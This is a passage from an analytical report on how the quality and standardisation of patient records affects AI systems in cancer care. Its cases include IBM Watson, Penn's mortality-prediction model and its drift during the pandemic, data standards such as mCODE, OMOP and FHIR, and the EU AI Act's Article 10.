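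STAT's two investigations are not fully consistent, since STAT reported in the first that the training included real cases. The mix of real and constructed cases may have differed between cancers. Constructed cases could plausibly have caused bad advice, because they tend to be tidier than real ones. If they did, the fault lay in how IBM and its partners chose the training cases, and more complete records at the hospitals that bought Watson would not have corrected it.

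Some of those hospitals worked around unreadable records by having staff enter the data. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. For one 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already identified. One of them found the background articles reassuring but said he had learned nothing new from the system. Hospitals could link Watson to their records instead, but this was expensive, and they were already paying $200 to $1,000 per patient.

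Local practice also affected how useful the advice was. In an unpublished Danish study, Watson agreed with the doctors in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96% for some cancers. Doctors outside the United States complained that Watson favoured American methods of care, which probably explains part of the difference, though the studies also covered different patients. Updating Watson was also slow. Mark Kris, its lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, called the process a struggle after new research changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week.

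### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston used Watson's technology to build a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which depended much more directly on patient records. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the system was meant to analyse the existing records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients so that doctors could give treatment advice and match patients with clinical trials.

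Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that MD Anderson's project with IBM began in 2012 and cost $62.1 million, but the hospital never put the system into use. The software had not been updated to work with the hospital's newest patient record system, so it could not use current patient data.

The records existed and doctors could read them, but nobody had done the engineering work to connect the software to them, so this is not a clear case of unavailable data. The hospital may have held back on that work because the project was already in trouble, in which case the lack of a connection was a result of the failure rather than its cause.

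The University of Texas System reviewed the project after costs had climbed. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the auditors found MD Anderson had skirted procurement rules. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* quotes the title of the auditors' report, which describes it as a special review of procurement procedures. The review is good evidence about the contracts, but it can't establish whether the system would have worked if the hospital had followed the rules.

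Lynda Chin, who led the project and left before it collapsed, gave STAT a more technical explanation. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read notes full of acronyms, shorthand and human errors. The team also had to work out how to test the system's safety and fit it into the daily work of doctors and nurses. Chin called the lack of data from other institutions a showstopper and said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients is not a very big number.

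If a hypothetical hospital's 10,000 patients were divided evenly by four stages, five mutation groups and five treatments, each of the 100 combinations would have 100 patients. Dividing them again by three bands of performance status would leave about 33 in each. If only 59% of patients had all the required values, as in the earlier five-field example, about 20 would remain. Real patients are not spread evenly, so the rarer combinations would have almost no patients. Filling in every missing value would bring the number back to 33, but raising it much further would require other hospitals' records.

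Chin's account is valuable because she saw the work first-hand, but she had a reason to stress technical obstacles, since the auditors had criticised procurement under her leadership. STAT also reports internal allegations of overspending, delays and mismanagement. IBM said her work was separate from Watson for Oncology, so her difficulties with medical records do not explain that product's unsafe recommendations.

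| Problem | System | Would better patient records have solved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes full of acronyms, shorthand and errors | Oncology Expert Advisor | Partly, but so would better text-reading software |
| Too few comparable patients | Oncology Expert Advisor | Only with records from other hospitals |
| No connection to the new record system | Oncology Expert Advisor | No |
| Overspending and broken procurement rules | Oncology Expert Advisor | No |
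| Training on a few constructed cases | Watson for Oncology | Only if its trainers had used the records |
| Advice based on one New York hospital's practice | Watson for Oncology | No |
| Slow response to new guidelines | Watson for Oncology | No |

The problems in the table occurred together in a single MD Anderson project, so the table cannot show how much each one mattered. There was no comparison project with clean records and the same management. The first problem is also smaller now, because current LLMs read clinical shorthand far better than Watson did.

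### A registry tool that stalled near 80%

A more recent project failed at a narrower task. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the US health system Nebraska Medicine shelved an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy peaked near 80%.

That figure alone is not enough to tell whether the charts or the software limited the tool's performance. The LLMs in the UNC Health registry study had F1 scores of about 0.8 for several fields, so the result is not unusual, though F1 and accuracy are different measures. A hospital could look for the cause by having two registrars code the same charts independently. If they agreed on 95% of the values, the charts would clearly contain the information and the software would be the problem. If they agreed on only 80%, ambiguous charts or coding rules would be a more likely explanation.

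The harm from a 20% error rate depends on what the rate measures. If it applies to each field separately and errors are independent, only 17% of cases with eight fields would be entirely correct (0.8⁸). The harm also depends on whether the software can identify its doubtful answers. Suppose a tool codes 1,000 reports and gets 800 right. If nothing distinguishes the 200 errors, registrars have to check every report. But if the tool marks 600 reports as high-confidence and gets 594 of those right, the other 400 reports contain 194 of the 200 errors, and registrars can concentrate on those reports.

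Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2023) describes a registry tool that works in this way, used by twelve SEER registries and one outside the programme. The tool attaches a confidence flag to every report. Registrars check a sample of the reports that meet the confidence threshold and review the others in full. The laboratory, which developed the tool, estimates that it saves 46,000 hours of work a year, equivalent to about 22 full-time staff. Accuracy improved greatly when the tool began to classify each case from a series of connected reports instead of from each report alone. The reports had not changed, so part of the earlier error came from how the software used them.

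A registry tool can also be judged by how much reading it saves registrars, as well as by its accuracy. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025) gives a hypothetical example from the British Columbia Cancer Registry, in which a system finds 1,000 reports of tumours that must be registered, along with 400 false positives. If a language tool cut the false positives to 100 without discarding any genuine reports, registrars would have 1,100 reports to read instead of 1,400, or 21% fewer. Nebraska's decision therefore shows that one tool was not good enough for one hospital's purposes, not that registry automation fails at 80% accuracy or that poor records limit its performance.

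### Predicting death at the University of Pennsylvania

Since January 2019, the University of Pennsylvania's health system has used a model to prompt oncologists to talk with seriously ill patients about their wishes. *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* explains that older prognostic tools failed to identify most patients who would die within 6 to 12 months and required doctors to spend time entering data. The Penn model takes its data directly from coded fields in the electronic health record.

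*Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention* lists three groups of inputs to the model: demographics, other illnesses, and laboratory results with some electrocardiogram data. Every Thursday, the model uses the previous 180 days of data to estimate the risk that each patient with an upcoming appointment will die within the next 180 days. If the risk exceeds 10%, the system prompts the clinician to have the conversation. The prompts include comparisons with colleagues and text messages, which clinicians can opt out of.

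The model distinguished well between patients who died and those who survived, with an AUC of 0.89 in a test on new patients. Its AUC for individual types of cancer ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. But its data would not show that Berg spends most of the day in bed, except perhaps indirectly, for instance through her blood results.

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results of a randomised trial of the model and its prompts. Groups of clinicians started using the system at different times, in random order, so researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The later report, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, covers 20,506 patients. Serious illness conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of visits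 by high-risk patients, and the share of patients receiving systemic cancer therapy, such as chemotherapy, near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

This is some of the strongest evidence that a system can improve cancer care with ordinary, incomplete records. The trial tested the predictions and the prompts together, so the model's share of the benefit is unknown. Even with both, 86.5% of high-risk visits had no such conversation. Doctors may often have had good reasons, such as an earlier conversation, but more accurate data alone would not make them act. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports a later trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, in which prompting both clinicians and patients only marginally increased documented conversations.

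Adding patients' own reports to EHR data can improve predictions. *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data* compared models that predicted death within six months from EHR data, patient reports or both. At a specialist cancer centre, the AUC was 0.82 with EHR data alone, 0.74 with patient reports alone and 0.86 with both. As with the gene expression assay in the Korean test of Watson, the gain came from collecting new information rather than repairing existing records.

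Some deaths may remain hard to foresee even with more data. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* studied patients who had died and identified a group whose predicted risk rose only shortly before death. These patients were less likely to receive the end-of-life care that guidelines recommend. A questionnaire might have caught early warning signs that were missing from their records, or there may have been no early signs.

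### When patients stopped having blood tests

The pandemic changed the inputs to the Penn model, while the model itself stayed the same. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analysed 237,336 visits to 18 cancer clinics in 2019 and 2020. They excluded March to May 2020, when stay-at-home orders were taking effect, and compared the months before and after.

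| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Visits with no preceding laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Visits flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Deaths within 180 days that the model had flagged | 58.8% | 42.3% |

The last row uses each patient's first visit in each period. When the researchers chose a random visit instead, the model flagged 71.5% of deaths before the pandemic and 59.8% later. This was a drop of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 17 using first visits.

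Overall mortality hardly changed, nor did patients' ages, other illnesses or laboratory values. But only about 76% of the later visits had preceding laboratory tests, compared with the 81.2% the researchers expected from the earlier pattern. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for visits without tests and 14.0% for visits with them. The model had probably learned to associate a lack of recent tests with better health, and that association became less reliable once people stayed away for fear of infection. If Berg had skipped her blood tests that summer, her score might have dropped even if her cancer was growing.

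The increase in visits without tests accounts for roughly 0.8 points of the 2.2-point fall in average predicted risk, as estimated from the published figures. The 24.1% of visits without tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5% and the rest averaged 14.0%, which gives the observed overall average of 11.0%. If only 17.7% of visits had lacked tests, as before the pandemic, the overall average would have been 11.8%, assuming that the two groups' averages stayed the same. Telemedicine could have lowered the overall average by only 0.2 points, since its visits averaged 10.3%, compared with 11.2% for visits in person. Some telemedicine visits also lacked tests, so the two effects overlap.

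That leaves more than half of the fall unexplained. Patients who still had tests may have had fewer of them, or the mix of patients may have changed in ways the coded data did not capture. Parikh and colleagues mention performance status and the amount of cancer as possible unrecorded changes. They may have missed some deaths in the later period, though they think counting these would probably have made the model look worse. The study covered a single health system. Scores began to return to normal towards the end of 2020.

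The preprint concludes that fewer laboratory tests and more telemedicine contributed to the decline. The summary of the journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), states only that fewer tests may have contributed. It also reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it can hold steady even though the model flagged far fewer of the patients who died. A patient whose risk falls from 11% to 9% no longer triggers a prompt, though she may keep her place in the ranking. A hospital that monitors only the AUC could miss such a change. Counting the prompts each month would have revealed it sooner.

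A more direct test of the cause would be to take patient records from before the pandemic, delete laboratory results in the pattern seen in 2020 and run the model again. Because everything else would stay the same, any additional deaths the model missed would be due to the missing results.

Drift can also produce too many alerts. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a model, not limited to cancer, that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission or death. The study measured drift before and during the pandemic to separate gradual changes in care from the pandemic's sudden effects. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, the research team said precision fell by 4% over five years, which meant about 18,000 more false positives by 2021. Hospitals need to check for both kinds of error, and they cannot assume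 that someone has already checked a widely used model. When Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, tested a mortality score from the software company Epic on patients with metastatic cancer, they knew of no earlier independent validation, although several medical centres were already using the score.

### Mammograms as a contrast

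Breast screening gives AI a much more uniform input. Each woman has the same kind of X-ray, taken under a common protocol, and the software doesn't need to reconstruct years of treatment from letters. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

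AI succeeded with standardised images after systems that depended on hospital notes had struggled, which suggests that uniform inputs help. But the trial compared screening with and without AI, using uniform images in both groups, so it did not compare good images with poor ones. Screening is also a narrower task than choosing a drug. The radiologist looks for signs of one disease, and further tests can soon show whether a suspicious area is cancer, whereas a treatment question may have several defensible answers. The Penn trial weakens the case for uniform inputs, because a model that used ordinary hospital data also improved care.

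Researchers could measure the value of uniform images by running the same software on mammograms of the same women taken under strict and loose protocols. Extra X-rays would expose the women to more radiation, so degrading existing images by computer would be more practical. Even a large effect would not show how much a missing EGFR result worsens a drug recommendation.

### What clinicians can report

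*Implementation of AI in oncology*, a review by Tene, Vique López and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which Hesso and colleagues collected 95 survey responses and 27 interviews from professionals in several countries about their needs and training for AI in cancer care. Tene and colleagues consider the sample relatively small and not representative. The study covered medical imaging technologies, so it provides little evidence about missing performance scores or treatment histories. Another study in the review used focus groups with 24 radiotherapy professionals, all from one centre.

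Samples of this size make any ranking of barriers uncertain. If half of 95 randomly chosen clinicians named poor data as a barrier, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The error could be larger with volunteers, because people with strong views on AI may be more likely to reply. The ranking also depends on the choices offered. A questionnaire that lists "poor data quality" once but divides cost into purchase, training and maintenance could lower cost's rank by splitting responses among the three options.

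Clinicians also notice some problems more easily than others. The nurse who typed patients' details into Watson knew how long it took, but an oncologist at Penn received no prompt when missing blood tests kept a patient's risk score below 10%. If that patient died, the oncologist might never have connected her death with the missing prompt, and so would have had no reason to mention it in a survey.

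## Data standards and their measured effects

Clinicians rarely notice missing data that triggers no alert, but software can count missing values automatically if a data standard specifies which values a record should contain and where they belong. Some standards define what staff record about a patient and how they code it. Separate frameworks help researchers judge whether a finished dataset suits a particular use, and other rules and checklists apply to the people who develop AI models and publish results about them.

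A data standard helps patients only if hospitals adopt it, their data improve, the better data make an AI system more accurate, and doctors then make better decisions. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A hospital can convert every record to a new format without filling in any missing values, and doctors can ignore an accurate system.

### Standards for recording cancer data

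mCODE, short for Minimal Common Oncology Data Elements, is a limited set of facts that most cancer care depends on, such as the diagnosis, stage, genomic results, treatments and outcome. It specifies where each fact belongs in a FHIR record and which codes to use for it. FHIR divides a record into blocks called resources, for example one for a diagnosis and one for an observation such as a laboratory result.

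The common data model of the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) is designed for research. It consists of fixed database tables, including tables for diagnoses, drugs and measurements, and a shared vocabulary for filling them. Once several hospitals have converted their records to this model, a researcher can write one query and have each hospital run it on its own database, so no patient's record has to leave the hospital.

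Structured pathology reporting takes effect earlier, when the pathologist writes the report. The pathologist fills in a template instead of dictating a paragraph. The template has an entry for each required item, such as tumour size, grade and the number of affected lymph nodes.

mCODE and OMOP organise information that somebody has already recorded, whereas a template can prompt the pathologist to look for something and write it down. If nobody counted the lymph nodes in Berg's specimen, converting the data to either standard later could not recover the number.

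A hospital can test a template by comparing how complete its reports are before and after adopting it. The comparison needs a strict definition of a complete report, because a pathologist can fill a compulsory field by choosing "cannot be assessed". It also needs a check for other changes made at the same time, such as new training or a new laboratory system. Data from hospitals that kept dictating during the same period would help separate the template's effect from the effects of those changes.

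### One EGFR result in coded form

Suppose the mutation in Berg's tumour is L858R, one of the most common EGFR mutations. Under mCODE, the laboratory's result would become a FHIR observation with the following content.

| Item | In the laboratory's PDF | In the coded record |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | "EGFR" | HGNC:3236, the gene's number in an international register |
| Result | "Mutation detected" | The code for "present" |
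| Change in the protein | "L858R" | p.(Leu858Arg), the standard notation |
| Patient and specimen | Name and biopsy number | Links to Berg's record and her biopsy |
| Date | Printed on the first page | A date field |

The result field has separate codes for "present", "absent" and "inconclusive", so analysts can tell a negative result from a blank. This removes the main cause of error in the earlier example, where an analyst read every blank as negative, but only if laboratories send their negative results.

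Software can then run three kinds of check. Completeness checks test whether the required values are present, so a record for Berg without an EGFR result would fail. Conformance checks test whether the values follow the rules, and would reject "EGFR+" in a field that accepts only a gene number. Plausibility checks flag unlikely or impossible values, such as a test dated before the biopsy.

A wrong result can pass all three checks. If a clerk coded Berg's result from the letter that calls her EGFR-negative, the value would be complete, correctly formatted and believable. A more thorough plausibility check could catch the mistake by comparing fields, because an EGFR-negative patient would not normally spend a year on an EGFR-targeted drug. But that check works only after her doctors have chosen the drug, which is too late for a system that advises on her first treatment.

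Combining the checks into a single score can also hide a serious gap. *New implementation of data standards for AI in oncology* (García-Lezana, Bobowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European research project EuCanImage grades its data. In the paper's sample report, 2 of the 18 checks for minimum required information fail, but the overall score is still 89.6%, even though those 18 checks carry half the total weight. The minimum required information includes whether the patient had cancer, so a researcher who accepted every record scoring above 85% could accept one that lacked this value.

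### Judging whether a dataset suits its purpose

The Use Case Specific Relevance and Quality Assessment (UReQA) assesses data for the specific question researchers want to answer instead of giving a general score. *Real-World Data Quality Framework for Oncology Time to Treatment Discontinuation Use Case*, a study by researchers at the drug company Merck, applied it to two American databases of patients with advanced head and neck cancer. The researchers wanted to measure how long patients stayed on a particular immunotherapy drug.

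That measure runs from a patient's first recorded dose to the last. The researchers count the drug as stopped if the patient dies during treatment, starts another drug, or has at least 120 days of recorded activity after the last dose. Missing dose records can therefore make treatment seem shorter than it was. If a patient received infusions for a year but the database lacked those from the second half, the measured duration would be about six months.

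The team listed 20 checks on drugs, treatment lines, deaths and follow-up, and ran those that apply to a drug given by infusion. The main differences between the databases were large.

| Check | Database A | Database B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with any cancer drug on record | 75.9% | 38.7% |
| Patients diagnosed since 2015 who received the drug being studied | 25.0% | 5.9% |
| Longest gap between two doses of that drug | 113 days | 824 days |
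| Patients with a recorded death | 63.7% | 31.0% |
| Precision of the date of death | Month and day | Year only |

The researchers concluded that database B might be unsuitable. It recorded only the year of death, which supports their conclusion because many patients with this disease live for only a short time. The other differences are weaker evidence. Database B covered all stages of disease, so the researchers had to identify advanced cases from stage and diagnosis codes. Those codes included spread to lymph nodes, which doctors can often treat with surgery or radiotherapy in head and neck cancer. Some of B's patients may therefore have needed no immunotherapy and lived longer, so part of the apparent gap in its records may reflect a real difference between the patients.

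Database A also had faults. Almost a third of its patients with a recorded death had clinical activity dated after they died. Most of these entries were probably late paperwork, since only 1.7% of the patients who died had activity 30 days or more after the death date. Only 53.4% of the database's orders for oral cancer drugs stated both the number of days supplied and the refills, so it would be less reliable for measuring how long patients took these drugs.

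The fields a database needs also depend on its purpose. Database A recorded performance status for 73.5% of patients but biomarker tests for only 6.0%, and Database B had no field for performance status. A might be useful for predicting survival, but neither database would provide much data for training a system to match drugs to mutations.

Two frameworks from medicines regulation address similar issues more broadly. The Quality, Characterization and Assessment of Real-World Data initiative (QCARD), led by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers the relevance and reliability of cancer data and their agreement with outside sources. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a general framework that also covers timeliness and how extensive a dataset is. Both were written for evidence about medicines, so a dataset that satisfies them may still arrive too late, or lack too many details,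 for use in advising on an individual patient.

Ontada, an American oncology data company, has applied these frameworks to its own database and published the results as conference abstracts. In *Improving Data Quality in Oncology Electronic Health Record (EHR)-Derived Databases for Research* (2025), Su, Herms and colleagues report that common variables were at least 80% complete. In *Enhancing Real-World Data (RWD) Quality* (2026), Su, Paulus and colleagues report more than 90% completeness for several groups of variables, including biomarkers, in 4,578 patients with multiple myeloma. Comparing the two figures does not show whether completeness improved over the year, because the earlier one covers many cancers and the later one only myeloma.

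Ontada also ran 26 automatic checks on the myeloma data. Sixteen found nothing wrong, and only two of the other ten found discrepancies in more than 1% of patients. These are good results, but outsiders would need to see the expected values and rules behind the checks to judge how demanding they were. Ontada also compared its death data with the National Death Index and reports a p-value of 0.9, which means the test detected no clear difference in survival between the sources. The p-value does not show how many individual deaths the company missed.

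According to its 2025 abstract, Ontada filled gaps in its data by having people and software extract more information from the charts, which brought completeness to 80%. It then used the FHIR and mCODE standards to put the values into a consistent format.

### What happened when hospitals converted their records

EuCanImage aims to combine scans with clinical data on more than 20,000 patients with breast, colorectal or liver cancer. Six university hospitals in Italy, Lithuania, Poland, Spain and Sweden contribute, along with national registries and two Dutch research institutions. García-Lezana and colleagues chose FHIR over OMOP mainly because they considered it better suited to storing and sharing data permanently.

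The doctors had to agree on what data to collect before anyone could convert a record. Between 10 and 20 of them met every two weeks for a year, and smaller groups for each organ then met every two weeks for another six months. They chose between 8 and 39 clinical variables for each of the project's seven research questions, partly by asking which data every hospital could supply.

Some hospitals already had coded data and needed little extra work. At others, trained staff who knew the medical vocabulary in English and the local language matched the terms by hand. Most of the required information was unstructured, so the project built online forms for it. Staff could fill these in directly or upload a spreadsheet, and a program converted the entries to FHIR.

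The study produced consistent data from hospitals that keep their records very differently, which shows that the method is workable. But it did not compare the completeness or accuracy of the same records before and after conversion, so it does not measure how much the method improved the data.

The University Hospital of Modena in Italy converted a much older collection to OMOP. *Preparing real-world data through common data model harmonization of cancer patient records* (Moscetti, Calanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 89,211 people, meant to cover patients with solid tumours seen since 2001. The hospital kept clinical data on paper until 2002 and then moved them between several computer systems.

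| Type of record | People with at least one | Share of all 89,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or other condition | 85,026 | 95.3% |
| Procedure | 80,167 | 89.9% |
| Death | 39,677 | 44.5% |
| Defined period of observation | 39,230 | 44.0% |
| Hospital or clinic visit | 15,923 | 17.8% |
| Drug | 13,998 | 15.7% |

Some of the 84% of patients with no drug data needed only surgery or follow-up. Others may have received drugs that the table doesn't show, because the hospital digitised its pharmacy only in the 2010s and Moscetti and colleagues suspect that the coded data capture tablets poorly. A model trained on this table could mistake a patient given chemotherapy in 2005 for one who never received it.

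Different parts of the record also appear to have become digital at different times. People with any drug record average 92 drug entries, while people with any recorded visit average about three visits. Patients cannot have received that many hospital drugs in so few visits, so the visit table is probably very incomplete.

More than half the people have no defined observation period. In OMOP, this period marks when the database would be expected to capture a patient's care, which helps researchers interpret missing records. If a patient's observation period at a hospital covers 2024 and includes no chemotherapy, she probably received none there that year. Without a defined period, the missing record could mean that she was treated before the relevant system existed.

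The conversion also exposed missing diagnosis dates, treatments with inconsistent start and end dates, and uncertain numbers of chemotherapy cycles. The team improved its reconstruction of treatment durations by going back to the original systems, although the study gives no figure for the improvement. The benefit came from people investigating the faults, which the conversion alone would not have corrected.

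Ziegler, Fischer and colleagues measured data loss during conversion to FHIR at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. In *Assuring End-to-End Data Quality for Analytics on FHIR* (2025), they compared the number of cancer diagnoses in the hospital's tumour documentation system, in the converted FHIR data, and in the final table for analysis. The counts before and after conversion differed by 0.1% to 0.63% for each year from 2018 to 2023, and by at most 1.5% for the six most common diagnoses in 2022. The final table matched the FHIR data exactly.

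These losses are far smaller than those that App and colleagues found in the US hospital where the FHIR extract lacked at least 80% of biomarker results. This is probably because Erlangen's conversion began with coded reports that German law requires hospitals to send to cancer registries, while many of the American results were in PDFs and notes. FHIR can carry coded values with little loss, but someone has to code the results in PDFs and notes first.

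The Erlangen test was also easier, since every cancer patient has a diagnosis and the researchers did not count stages or biomarkers. Comparing totals can hide errors, because the counts would still match if the conversion dropped 20 diagnoses and duplicated 20 others. In 2022, the FHIR data contained more diagnoses than the source, so lost records cannot be the only cause of the differences. The hospital changed its documentation system in 2020 and 2021, which may have contributed. Matching each patient's diagnosis at every step of the conversion would be a stricter test.

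### Effects on predictions and care

None of these three projects trained a cancer model on the same patients' data before and after conversion. García-Lezana and colleagues say their main limitation is that nobody has yet validated whether their data models are suitable for developing AI. Better-organised data may well produce better predictions, but the conversion work alone cannot establish that.

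Researchers could test the effect of a data standard directly by training one model on each hospital's original fields and another on the standardised fields, then comparing their predictions for new patients. Both models would need to be of the same type and use the same patients and outcome. The patients would have to match because a conversion that rejects incomplete records could seem to improve a model by removing the hardest cases.

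The benefit of standard names and units might depend on where researchers test the model. Within one hospital, a model can learn that "ALB" and "albumin" refer to the same blood test, so standard names may add little. Standard names and units could matter much more when researchers test the model at a second hospital, because they would prevent mix-ups like those described for albumin in the myeloma records.

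Standards could also help by letting developers combine patient records from many hospitals, even if no record became more complete. At MD Anderson, 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few for some of the comparisons the Watson team wanted to make. Twenty hospitals with compatible data might supply enough patients with a rare mutation. An experiment should measure this benefit of a larger sample separately from the effect of cleaner data by comparing pooled and single-hospital datasets of equal size.

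Standardisation might sometimes reduce a model's accuracy. If a hospital converts a detailed description of a cancer's spread to the single value M1, a model can no longer distinguish one small deposit from twenty large ones. This loss of detail could outweigh the gain from consistent codes, particularly for a model that can already read free text.

An effect on care would be harder still to demonstrate. Researchers could randomly choose which hospitals receive coded biomarker results first, then count how many patients with a treatable mutation get the right drug. The possible benefit depends on how often oncologists already find the results without coding. Suppose 150 of 1,000 lung cancer patients carry an EGFR mutation, and their oncologists find the result in the PDF report for 95% of them. Coded results could then correct the treatment of at most seven or eight patients, however good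 the software was. If the oncologists found only 70%, up to 45 patients could benefit.

The Penn trial shows that a system fed by coded fields can change care. It compared clinicians with and without prompts, and both groups worked with the same kind of record, so it did not measure the value of adopting a new standard.

### What developers report about their data

Readers of a published model need to know how good its data were. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 main items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. They should define each variable, explain how they handled missing values, and describe what users should do when input data are poor or unavailable. A study with bad data can still meet the checklist if it reports those data accurately.

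PROBAST helps reviewers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results. It covers the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. An updated version, PROBAST+AI, adapts the tool to machine learning and has reviewers assess a model's development separately from its evaluation.

Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, examined 45 studies of cancer models published between February 2024 and January 2025. They took the 15 newest studies that met their criteria in each of three areas: diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. They assessed these studies using the reporting checklists TRIPOD+AI and CREMLS, along with the original PROBAST.

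Every study described how its data were collected, but 69% did not report known problems with data quality, and 62% did not report bias from the method of collection. None explained how extreme values were handled. None gave the information needed to detect later changes in the data, such as the fall in blood tests that affected the Penn model. In 93% of studies, the researchers did not compare the main variables in the development data with those in the evaluation data.

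These figures give the share of studies that don't mention data problems. Such a study may have had none, or its researchers may not have looked. The sample is also small and recent, and 60% of the studies had first authors at Chinese institutions, so the percentages may not apply to all cancer models.

Smiley and colleagues nevertheless rated 89% of the studies as having a low overall risk of bias, which seems generous. Under PROBAST, a study should receive a low overall rating only if it is low-risk in all four areas. In the review's detailed results, only 22 of the 45 studies (49%) met that condition, and most of the others were unclear in at least one area. In 13 studies, the reviewers could not tell whether the choice or measurement of predictors had introduced bias. Better reporting would have let readers judge whether missing or faulty data had distorted the results, though it would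 not necessarily have made the models more accurate.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European Union law sets standards for the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data to suit the system's purpose, represent the patients the system is meant for well enough, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. Developers must also identify any gaps that prevent them from complying and work out how to address them.

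Several of these requirements match problems in earlier cancer systems. The data must take account of the place where the system will be used, and some hospitals outside the United States found Watson's advice too American. Developers must also look for bias, especially where a system's output affects its future input. That could happen if a mortality model prompted doctors to record performance status more often in the patients it flagged.

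If a system is built without training on data, such as a decision tree that experts write from a guideline, its developer has to meet Article 10's requirements only for the data used in testing. For every system, the article covers the datasets used to build and test it, and does not require Berg's own chart to be complete when her oncologist asks for advice.

Nobody can yet measure the article's effect on cancer software, because the high-risk rules are not in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, which include the EU's rules for medical devices. Software that recommends a cancer treatment usually counts as a medical device and needs an outside body's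 assessment, so the later date would normally apply.

Both dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. One reason for the postponement was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of them, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

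Article 10 of the AI Act may never apply in its present form to medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written before the amendments became final, that the Omnibus kept AI medical devices in the high-risk category. But in December 2025 the European Commission had proposed making the medical device rules the main framework. Another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, writes in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* that this change would exempt these devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission made particular ones applicable. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a June 2026 progress note from the Council of the EU.

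The requirements could also return by another route, because under the Omnibus, the laws in the group that medical devices would join are expected to include equivalent requirements eventually. For now, a company developing cancer software has to prepare for rules whose content and date could change before August 2028.

### The cost of coded fields

Someone has to enter coded data, and even small additions take up time in a busy clinic. For example, a new form with 20 fields that each take an oncologist 15 seconds would add five minutes per patient, or an hour for a clinic with 12 patients. The clinic could save most of that time by taking age, sex and laboratory results from existing systems and asking the oncologist only for what nobody else knows, such as the patient's performance status.

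Manual entry also introduces errors. *Measuring the Coverage of the HL7® FHIR® Standard in Supporting Data Acquisition* (Bikkanuri, Robins and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people copying data from medical records made between 70 and 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields. At the higher error rates, making a field compulsory could replace many blanks with wrong values, which are harder for software to detect.

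Bikkanuri and colleagues examined how much of this copying FHIR could make unnecessary. They compared FHIR's definitions with the 768 items collected by three American registries, for injuries, strokes and surgery. FHIR had a place for 613 of them (80%), ranging from 71% for the injury registry to 92% for the surgical one. This is an upper limit, because the team compared documents and did not test whether any hospital's system held the values. None of the three was a cancer registry, and a cancer registry's items on stage and genomics could fit better or worse.

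Coded fields also fall behind medical knowledge. American registries made EGFR and ALK results compulsory in 2021, well over a decade after doctors began prescribing EGFR-targeted drugs. Pathologists long classified breast tumours as HER2-positive or HER2-negative, because only HER2-positive tumours responded to HER2 drugs. In 2022, a drug proved effective for some tumours that had counted as negative but had a low level of HER2. A database that recorded only "negative" could not identify those patients, but the original pathology reports often could, because they gave a score.

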